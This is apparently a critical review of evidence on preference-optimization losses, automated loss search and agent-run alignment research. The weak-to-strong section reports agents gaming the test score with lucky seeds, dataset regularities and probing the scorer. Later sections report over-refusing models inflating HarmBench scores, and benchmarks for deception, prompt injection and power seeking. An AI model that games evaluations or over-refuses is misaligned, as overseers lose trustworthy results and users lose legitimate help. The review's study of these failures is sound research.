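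The account fits their results on language models, where the groups differed most on tasks of medium difficulty. But they classified the tasks as easy, medium or hard after seeing where the gap appeared. A stronger test would be to use a model's size and a new dataset to predict whether the gap will appear, then train the models to check.

### Twenty losses at one scale

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 other losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five seeds each. Li trained the models on pairs of their own solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them on that benchmark's 1,319 test problems. ORPO had the highest average score at 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO's 49.8% ($p = 0.013$). A Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons lowered the significance threshold to 0.0026, so no loss was significantly better than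 DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li concludes that changes to the loss are worth about one point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. The recommendation may be sound, but this experiment was unlikely to detect a better loss. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. But the standard deviation between seeds was typically 2.2 points, and with that much noise and the corrected threshold, a true gain would have to be 7 to 8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Even if ORPO's true advantage were as large as measured, the test would have missed it more than half the time. The uncorrected 95% interval for that advantage runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points.

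The spread of the scores also suggests that the losses differ. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the other 18 averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while seed noise of the reported size would produce only about 1.1. IPO beat DPO twice, by 2.6 points in this comparison and by 3.2 points in a separate set of runs with three seeds.

These calculations assume that changing the seed changed the training run, which is doubtful. After the main runs, Li discovered that the training program never passed the seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and used seed 0 every time. DPO at 1.5B had scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. After fixing the fault and retraining, Li got 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2%. SimPO's average fell from 43.4 to 38.7%.

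The fault may also affect the comparison of 20 losses. For 12 of them, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds, yet the results list a spread in test accuracy for every loss. Identical models that always choose the most likely next word should get identical scores, so it is unclear what that spread measures. If the spread leaves out the effect of data order, the real uncertainty is larger than reported.

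### SimPO at an unusual setting

Li says the 20 losses ran at their published default settings. Appendix B lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. It also lists $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO and KTO (a loss that learns from single answers marked good or bad), but in SimPO $\beta$ multiplies an average per token instead of a sum over the whole answer.

Other teams use much higher values of $\beta$. Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 1 to 2.5, and Fan and colleagues ran SimPO with 2 and 10. Gorbatovski and colleagues found best values from 0.5 to 20. Their setup closest to Li's was Qwen models learning mathematics, where the best value was 20, or 200 times Li's. The best $\beta$ for DPO on the 7B Qwen model was 0.1, so the shared value happened to suit the baseline.

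With such a low $\beta$, training continues at almost full strength on pairs that the model already separates well and that need no more training. The strength with which training acts on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g = \ell_w - \ell_l$ is the preferred answer's lead per token. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this factor falls from 0.62 at $g = 0$ to 0.38 at $g = 1$. With Li's settings it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, because the required lead $\gamma/\beta$ is 5 per token, which would make each token of the preferred answer about 150 times as likely as each token of the rejected one.

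Fan and colleagues found that this can greatly lower a model's win rate. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO on pairs of similar quality. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 6$, where the strength also barely changes with $g$, the model won 3% of comparisons. With $\gamma = 1$, it won 49%. Li's result is therefore good evidence against using SimPO at $\beta = 0.1$ on a small model, but very weak evidence against SimPO in general.

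### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

SimPO came last at 1.5B but first at 7B, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. Li presents this as a complete reversal caused by model size. The 7B scores are effectively from single runs, because the repaired seeds were used only at 1.5B and 3B. SimPO's 2.0-point lead is small compared with the 4.0-point difference between two DPO runs at 3B.

The reversal also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer. The strict program accepts an answer only in the required format, while the flexible one looks for a number anywhere in the text. The table gives both scores. The 1.5B figures come from the runs before the seed repair.

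| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible scoring, DPO is the best of the five at 7B and SimPO is fourth. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, and on these figures it accounts for SimPO's entire lead. At 3B, one DPO run raised the strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%, so whether training helped depends on the scoring rule.

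SimPO improved greatly relative to the other methods between 1.5B and 7B, by either measure. On the flexible score, it trailed DPO by 6.8 points at 1.5B and by 4.0 at 7B, where it no longer trailed SFT. So rankings at 1.5B are a poor guide to rankings at 7B, but the claim that SimPO is the best choice for larger models rests on one run and one scoring rule.

### What a collapsing spread means

Li also reports that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The 19.3-point gap is between SimPO and a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method rather than a preference loss. DPO, IPO and KTO were within 3.2 points of each other.

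A score on MATH has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking there is noise. More importantly, all these models had trained only on GSM8K problems. Whichever method was used, their average on three general reasoning tests stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Training hardly changed performance on those tests, so they can't distinguish one method from another.

The result therefore applies only to the trained models. Testing the losses themselves would require training again on MATH problems. Gorbatovski and colleagues did something close to this when they repeated their training and search on summaries, chat and mathematics.

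### Two more comparisons with tuning

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, is the largest comparison by number of runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. For each algorithm, they varied three settings with three values each, chosen after consulting the methods' inventors. On summaries, models trained with DPO and IPO each beat the starting model in 69% of comparisons. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, DPO again won 69%, but IPO won only 51%.

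With 200 prompts, that 18-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. It could still be due to tuning. Spangher and colleagues tried only three values per setting, and DPO did best at the lowest learning rate on every task, which suggests that an even lower rate might have worked better. They also used a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't apply directly to the usual version, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. They name IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but a 51% win rate on one of two datasets doesn't support that.

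Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO for someone who can't run a wide hyperparameter search. They trained a Phi-3 Medium model on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another. They also tried LN-DPO, which is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length. The three performed similarly at their best settings. In direct comparisons at those settings, SimPO won 51.1% and DPO won 47.5%, and SimPO's answers were 23% shorter. When each loss used a setting that only a quarter of its runs had beaten, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%.

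This suggests SimPO is easier to tune than DPO, but Fan and colleagues proposed their own loss because they found SimPO hard to tune. The two findings are compatible because the teams searched different ranges. Ahrabian and colleagues kept $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.6, well below the value of 6 at which SimPO collapsed. For DPO, they included $\beta$ values of 0.3 and 0.5, higher than any value Gorbatovski and colleagues found to be best, and many of their DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. They also tried 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to get a good result by luck.

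### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

The table lists the leads over DPO in points. The measures differ from row to row, so only the signs and rough sizes are comparable.

| Comparison | IPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, four chat settings | −11.3 to +2.0 | +2.0 to +9.9 | −15.4 to +3.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8B chat model | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 14B model, mathematics | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
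| Ahrabian and colleagues, safety and helpfulness | | +3.6 | |
| Li, 1.5B model, mathematics | +2.6 | −11.5 | +4.1 |
| Li, 7B model, mathematics | −2.5 | +2.0 | |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries | 0 | | |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpful and harmless answers | −18 | | |

IPO, SimPO and ORPO each beat DPO in some rows and lose to it in others. Gorbatovski and colleagues and Ahrabian and colleagues, who searched most widely over the settings of each loss, found the smallest differences, as would be expected if many of the larger differences came from settings and pipelines. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that any of the three is better than well-tuned DPO.

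Li's results also don't show that the losses are equally good, because Li did not run an equivalence test. ORPO and IPO led on the 1.5B model by enough to justify repeating the experiment with working seeds and tuned settings. There is stronger evidence that comparing answers works better than scoring them separately, but that advantage is also missing in some settings. Cal-DPO was 3.6 points behind DPO on the 8B chat model and 2.4 points ahead of it in Li's experiment.

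Most of these comparisons also use one set of preference pairs per task, though the choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of loss. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the same 8B model with DPO on pairs from different sources. The model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before this training. It reached 63.4 when the preferred answers came from a 3B model and the rejected ones from a 1.5B model, but fell below its starting average when the preferred answers came from a 72B model and the rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model. The choice of pairs can therefore determine whether preference training helps at all, and a loss that beats DPO on one set of pairs has not been tested on others.

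## Preference losses found by automated search

An automated search can test many more preference losses than a person would design by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about 100 losses. They recommend one, which they named DiscoPOP, and report that it beats DPO at dialogue and transfers to other tasks.

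### How GPT-4 searched

Lu and colleagues first showed GPT-4 the code and scores of four established losses, including DPO and IPO. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss. If the code failed basic checks, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Otherwise, a program used the loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs, which took half an hour on eight GPUs. The trained model then answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, and the average grade guided its next proposal.

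The published log shows that GPT-4 sometimes misread these scores. It wrote that its first new loss, which scored 7.71, had outperformed IPO, which had scored 7.84. Two proposals later, it wrote that a loss with 7.74 had slightly beaten DPO, which had 7.89. Still, in a smaller trial with image classifiers, the search did worse when GPT-4 couldn't see the scores.

### The DiscoPOP loss

Let $\rho = r_w - r_l$ be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, and DiscoPOP blends it with an exponential loss:

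$$L_{\text{DiscoPOP}} = (1-w)\,\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + w\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\rho}{0.05}\right).$$

When $\rho$ is well below zero, $w$ is almost 0 and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's. When $\rho$ is well above zero, the loss is almost entirely the exponential term. The slope of that term is $1+e^{-\beta\rho}$ times DPO's, so DiscoPOP's gradient is up to twice as large on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

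Near $\rho = 0$, the loss oddly increases with $\rho$. As $\rho$ rises, $w$ moves weight from the DPO term, which is about 0.69 there, to the exponential term, which is about 1, and this raises the total faster than the two terms fall. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes $\rho$ upwards, measured as the slope times −1,000, at $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the search.

| $\rho$ | −10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
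|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| DiscoPOP | 31 | −39 | 30 | 7 |

DiscoPOP's updates favour the rejected answer when $\rho$ is between $-2.4$ and $1.4$, and every pair starts training inside this range, at $\rho = 0$. It isn't clear how most pairs leave it, but when Lu and colleagues trained a model on film reviews, 92% of the pairs ended above the range and 1.35% inside it.

The paper suggests that the region may help by catching mislabelled pairs. The two reviews in a trapped pair differed by an average of 0.98 on a sentiment scale, compared with 3.9 for the other pairs. But pairs below the region, which the model ranked wrongly, differed by only 1.14. (The published table gives this figure for pairs above the region, but its averages are consistent only if the entries for pairs above and below are swapped.) Any loss, including DPO, will probably leave ambiguous pairs near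 or below zero, so the small difference in trapped pairs doesn't show that the region is useful.

The region also makes DiscoPOP sensitive to $\beta$, because its width is proportional to $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the region stretches from −11.9 to 7.2, and a model trained at that value to write positive reviews kept writing mostly negative ones. At $\beta = 2.5$ and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$, so it could not have penalized losses that failed at other values.

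### Two copies of DPO

Lu and colleagues compared DiscoPOP with two DPO models, one they trained themselves and the official release of the model whose recipe they followed. The rows for AlpacaEval 2, the first of their held-out tests, give win rates in percent.

| Measure | DPO | DPO, official model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, the search score | 7.888 | 7.810 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
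| The same, corrected for length | 12.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, against the starting model | 78.7 | 75.8 | 79.3 |
| The same, corrected for length | 63.3 | 59.9 | 65.2 |

On the search score, DiscoPOP leads DPO by 0.028, while the two DPO models differ by 0.078. If that difference is typical of two runs with the same loss, a single score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, and the best of 100 losses no better than DPO would appear to lead by about 0.15. The highest-scoring loss in the search led by only 0.09. An estimate from two models is very rough, but the search scores alone are weak evidence that any of the losses improved on DPO.

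The losses' MT-Bench scores in the search hardly predicted their later results on AlpacaEval 2 (against GPT-4, corrected for length). Among the seven losses that Lu and colleagues kept, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.14. The loss that came first in the search came sixth of seven on AlpacaEval 2.

### The held-out tests of DiscoPOP

AlpacaEval 2 uses new single-turn questions, but Lu and colleagues ran it on the models they had already trained during the search, so the training data, starting model and trained weights were all the same. The judge was again a version of GPT-4. The test therefore shows how well those particular models answer other questions. At most, the results weakly support the claim that DiscoPOP wins on its search task. DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 is 2.0 points higher than DPO's, a lead of about 1.4 standard errors when counting only chance variation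 in the questions, and the official DPO model nearly matches DiscoPOP after the length correction.

The second test is better because it required new training. The researchers trained the same starting model on about 8,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge its summaries of 694 other posts. The model trained with DiscoPOP beat the human-preferred summaries 87.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for DPO. DiscoPOP was also slightly behind on two of the other three measures, and all the differences were under one point. This is evidence that DiscoPOP works on a new dataset and task, but not that it improves on DPO there.

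The third test differed most from the search setting. The researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They tested both losses at the same nine values of $\beta$, so the comparison was fair to DPO. DiscoPOP generally earned a higher reward than DPO, and for $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1 it also stayed closer to the reference model. This is the only held-out test that favours the claim of a gain on a wider target distribution. The paper reports the results as curves, with each point averaged over ten rounds of text generation, not ten training runs.

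None of these tests provides much evidence about performance on new tasks from the search distribution. Getting that evidence would require testing on other chat datasets and with other models of a similar size.

Lu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for any of the tests. They also tested all seven losses before choosing which one to call DiscoPOP, and they chose it partly because it had done consistently well, so the held-out tasks were used for selection. In the first two tests, they ran DPO at a single setting from a strong published recipe. This was a reasonable baseline, but the search had tried about 100 losses at that setting. A useful control would have used the same number of runs to tune DPO's own $\beta$ and learning rate.

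DiscoPOP is easy for others to test because TRL, a widely used fine-tuning library, lists it as an option on the documentation page *dpo trainer*. As of late 2026, however, there appears to be no published independent comparison between DiscoPOP and DPO.

### Searching on simulated robots

GPT-4 wrote the losses, graded the models during the search and judged two of the three held-out tests. A loss that happened to produce the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly could therefore have done well in the search and on those two tests. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, avoided this by searching on simulated robots, where the simulator provides the true score, and then using one of the losses to train a language model.

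Passing such a distant test is stronger evidence because the two domains share few quirks that a loss could exploit. Suppose one in five losses found by search is good in general. A good loss passes a nearby test 90% of the time and a distant one 60% of the time, while an overfitted loss passes them 50% and 10% of the time. Passing the nearby test raises the probability that a loss is good from 20% to 31%, but passing the distant test raises it to 60%. Failing the distant test is less informative, lowering the probability to 10% compared with 5% for the nearby test, because even good losses often fail when so much changes.

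In the main search task, a simulated four-legged robot that can already walk learns to walk without one of its legs. It learns from 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, with the better run in each pair marked. The researchers started from the ORPO loss and replaced two of its fixed functions with small neural networks, one in the imitation term and one in the comparison. They then used evolution strategies to adjust these networks over 256 generations of 256 candidates, about 65,000 in all.

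One search used data of mixed quality, in which the preferred run was sometimes a poor one. With the resulting loss, the robot scored an average of 3,485 over 25 training runs, compared with 2,425 with ORPO. The same loss also beat ORPO on a one-legged hopping robot that had to learn from scratch, scoring 1,735 against 975. A loss found by searching on the hopping robot itself scored only 1,099.

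For the language-model test, Alfano and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on the preference data used by Lu and colleagues, after replacing half the answers with ones from a weaker model. The model trained with the new loss reached 62% accuracy on test pairs, compared with 57% for ORPO, and its answers won 53% of direct comparisons with ORPO's. With about 800 prompts, 53% is only 1.7 standard errors above an even split. ORPO was the only baseline, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found it weak in its original single-stage form.

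### The revised results

The published version of this work, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2025), makes a stricter comparison. Alfano and colleagues tuned 11 existing methods separately for each robot dataset but kept the settings of the searched losses fixed. The table gives average scores over 25 runs on the four-legged robot when some of the preference labels are wrong.

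| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method for each column | 3,683 | 3,192 | 2,530 | 2,049 |
| Loss searched with 30% flipped | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,735 | 3,417 |
| Loss searched on mixed-quality data | 3,206 | 1,319 | −1,625 | −3,967 |

The loss found with 30% of labels flipped clearly generalized within the simulator. It beat the best tuned method by about 1,200 points on data with 20% flipped, which none of the searches had used. The loss in the last row, found on mixed-quality data, failed badly on the same robot when only the labels changed. Another search on mixed-quality data, which could also change the outer $\log\sigma$ function, found a loss that held up much better and scored 2,681 with 30% flipped. Two searches on the same data can therefore produce losses that generalize very differently.

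On language models, the searched losses did poorly or at best matched CPO, an existing loss that combines imitation with a comparison of the two answers. TA-MPO, which the researchers designed by hand using what they had learned from the robots, did carry over. The revised results are evidence that the searched losses don't transfer directly, though they suggest that people can get useful ideas from a simulator that takes little compute.

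The formulas suggest one possible reason for the failure. Let $d$ be the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected runs. In simplified form, one of the objectives found on mixed-quality data is an imitation term plus

$$1.7\,d + 0.33\,d^2 + 0.36\,d^3,$$

which training tries to maximize. The slope of this expression is 1.7 at $d = 0$, about 13 at $d = 3$ and about 990 at $d = 30$. Its behaviour depends heavily on how large $d$ usually is, and there is no reason to expect the same range for robot movements and text. DPO's slope can never exceed $\beta$.

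The simulator was also a poor guide to how TA-MPO should change during training. Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules, which ranked in the opposite order on language models and on the robots. Choosing the best schedule in the simulator would therefore have meant picking the worst of the three for language models. Three items will come out in exactly reverse order by chance one time in six, so this may be a coincidence.

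## Alignment methods found by AI researchers

In the search that produced DiscoPOP, GPT-4 wrote the losses and an ordinary program did most of the rest. By 2026, AI agents could run almost the whole search. They read earlier papers, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a model with it and used the score to decide what to try next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two studies of such agents that year. The agents searched for alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI system behave as people intend. In both studies, the agents scored well above human researchers on the search tasks, but it is less clear how well their methods work outside those tasks.

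### Learning from a weaker teacher

The study from April 2026 deals with weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems whose answers they can't reliably judge. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. The weak one labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong one has to learn the task from those labels. Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents search for the best way to train the strong model. (This is not the team that compared optimizers for language models.)

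Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels, and $a_{\text{student}}$ is its accuracy after training with the method being tested. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 75% has a PGR of 0.75, and one at 58% has a PGR of −0.1 because it is less accurate than its teacher.

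Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which in this example is 0.07 on the PGR scale, before counting error in the other two accuracies.

The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student's three tasks were to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. The agents searched for training methods on the chat task, and the researchers kept the math and code tasks to test whether those methods transferred.

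### Unlimited access to the test score

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels.

Both figures come from a test set whose labels the agents could not see, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the PGR each time. They used these scores to decide which ideas to pursue, which to drop and which trained model to keep. The agents therefore used the test set as a selection set, or even as a search task, and Wen and colleagues call it a validation set. The 0.97 shows that the method does well on the task it was found on, though the score is probably somewhat too high.

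The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some repeatedly picked lucky random seeds, some exploited regularities in how the researchers had built the datasets, and some used the scoring system to learn about the answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

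The test set for each task had a second part meant to catch overfitting. For chat, this part came from different collections of preferences, and for math and code, it came from competition problems or harder programming exercises. On math and code, methods that relied on regularities in the data also passed the second part, probably because the researchers had built both parts in much the same way, so both contained the same regularities. The agents therefore searched only on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find.

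### From chat to math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

To test transfer, Wen and colleagues used two of the agents' ideas from the chat task to train new students on math and code. They could tune the settings for each task but not change the method. The best idea from the search reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other idea reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. That idea relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code than on math.

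Anthropic notes that 0.47 on code is still double the best human-tuned result. That is a gain of about 0.24 over the human baseline, compared with 0.74 on the chat task, so roughly a third of the gain carried over to code. This is real evidence of transfer, because the researchers retrained the student on new data, but it comes from only two new tasks, both with the same pair of models.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration scored 0.5 points higher on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this method as the agents' most effective. According to the technical report, it was a different method that had reached 0.78 in the search, so the trial did not test the one that reached 0.97.

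The method first asks the untrained strong model to choose between two replies, wording the question several ways and showing the replies in both orders. A program records how strongly the model favours each reply. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first.

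That explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The only evidence on whether the agents' methods work on production models is one inconclusive trial, which did not test the best method.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or train the small models on answers from a more capable model.

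Three to five benchmarks guided each search. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap closed,

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}},$$

which resembles PGR but has a perfect score as its upper end. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is $(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 40\%$. If it fails to improve one benchmark at all, its score is zero. This discourages methods that fit a single benchmark.

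The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. It was meant to test the same underlying behaviour with different material. The researchers also ran the chosen methods on larger models. The table gives the geometric mean of the gap closed in the search and describes both tests.

| Failure | Gap closed in search | Hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Text adventure games | 2×, same family |
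| Deception under pressure | 82% | New dataset | 4.5×, same family |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | New dataset with tool use | 2×, same family |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | New dataset | 1.8×, new family |
| Social bias | 60% | New format and occupations | 2×, new family |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of a search benchmark | 3.7×, same family |
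| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a search benchmark | 4.7×, new family |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | New dataset | 2.7×, same family |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2×, new family |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | New dataset with repeated pushback | 2×, same family |

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the search scores are too high because each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. If a search used three benchmarks of that size and starting accuracy was near 50%, luck could add about 10 points to the percentage of the gap that the winner closed. That would matter for sycophancy but could explain only a small part of the reward hacking result. According to Anthropic, repeated searches on deception closed 85% of the gap on average, so at least the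 deception score was not a single lucky result.

### What the hidden benchmarks show

For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The researchers chose each method by its search score alone, so the result isn't biased by selection on the hidden benchmark.

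But the researchers compared the agents' methods with an untrained model. Many published methods reduce sycophancy or jailbreaks somewhat, and almost any sensible safety training might beat no training. Most of the agents' methods refined published ones. For power seeking, for example, 95% used some form of preference optimization, mostly DPO. To measure a gain in the sense used here, the researchers would also have to tune a published method and score it on the hidden benchmark.

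Chen and colleagues compare the agents with people, but on the benchmarks that guided the agents' search. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven failures the proposals covered. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, while the people could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. The scoring rule adds to the agents' advantage, because a proposal that helps greatly on two benchmarks but not on a third scores zero, and an agent can discover the problem and fix it in its next attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people.

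The hidden benchmarks also test only models that the agents had already trained, whereas the tests on larger models require running the method again from a different starting point. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the best hidden score and ran it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The larger models also did better on the hidden benchmarks than they had before training.

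Four of the ten larger models came from a different developer, which makes the result more convincing. However, the result covers only one larger model per failure, and none of these models had more than about 14 billion parameters. The hidden benchmark had also been used to choose the method, so it was no longer an independent test, though the bias is probably small. If the three finalists were equally good, choosing the one that scored best on 200 questions would inflate its score by about 3 points. The larger model's score should be inflated less, since luck in the first training run doesn't carry over to the next.

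### Searching on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues believe the methods generalized because the searches used several benchmarks. To check, they ran searches with only one benchmark each (Appendix D.1). For prompt injection, a team of agents searched on Open Prompt Injection alone. The researchers then retrained the winning method and tested it on the other benchmarks from the main study. The last column shows the share of the gap it closed.

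| Benchmark | Role in the main study | Gap closed by the single-benchmark winner |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Search | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | Search | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | Search | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | Hidden | 69.4% |

The researchers conclude that the method fits one benchmark and doesn't fix the failure in general. The two Tensor Trust results support this conclusion, but they are the only results the text mentions. The accompanying chart also shows an InjecAgent score almost as high as the score on the benchmark used for the search.

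The main study used InjecAgent as its hidden benchmark for prompt injection. The single-benchmark winner would have passed easily if it had been tested in the same way as the others. One hidden benchmark is therefore not enough to tell a general fix from a narrow one, even when it comes from a new dataset and uses a different format. This weakens the evidence from the main study's ten successes, since each also relied on one hidden benchmark.

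The experiment also doesn't show that searching on three benchmarks leads to better results on unseen benchmarks. The winner from the main study presumably improved on both Tensor Trust tests, but the agents had used those tests to find it. InjecAgent is the only benchmark that neither search used, and both winners did well on it. A clearer experiment would leave out each of the three benchmarks in turn, search on the other two, and test on the one left out.

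The researchers ran a larger version of the experiment for jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on its own benchmark in the first team, 24% in the second and 79% in the third. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three measures that had not been used in its search, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

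That average is hard to interpret. In the version on Anthropic's site, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* uses three measures. One is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, and the other two measure resistance to harmful requests. A model that refused more requests of every kind would score lower on the first measure and higher on the other two, so the average could stay near zero. For each winner, one measure rose and two fell, so none of them improved resistance on both unseen benchmarks. The average alone doesn't establish that these methods transferred poorly, though that broader conclusion seems right.

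These searches also show that a model can easily score well on a single safety benchmark by refusing too often. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

### Audits as a transfer test

The final test in the study is an audit with an open-source tool called Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a new situation meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. Sonnet 4.6 also grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower scores are safer.

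Nobody used the audit to choose a method in the main study, so it is an independent test. It also has no fixed list of questions that a method could fit. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length. When the researchers ran the methods on the larger models, the audit scores were as good as or better than before training. The larger-model results are the study's best evidence of transfer because they combine a new training run with a test that wasn't used to choose the methods.

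The audits also have weaknesses. One model writes the situations and grades the responses, so any flaw in its judgement affects both. It belongs to the same family as the agents that designed the training, so they may have similar standards for good behaviour. The researchers told the auditing model which behaviour to provoke, so passing is weak evidence that a model avoids other kinds of misbehaviour.

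For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking by search score, with 100 conversations each.

| Place in the search ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

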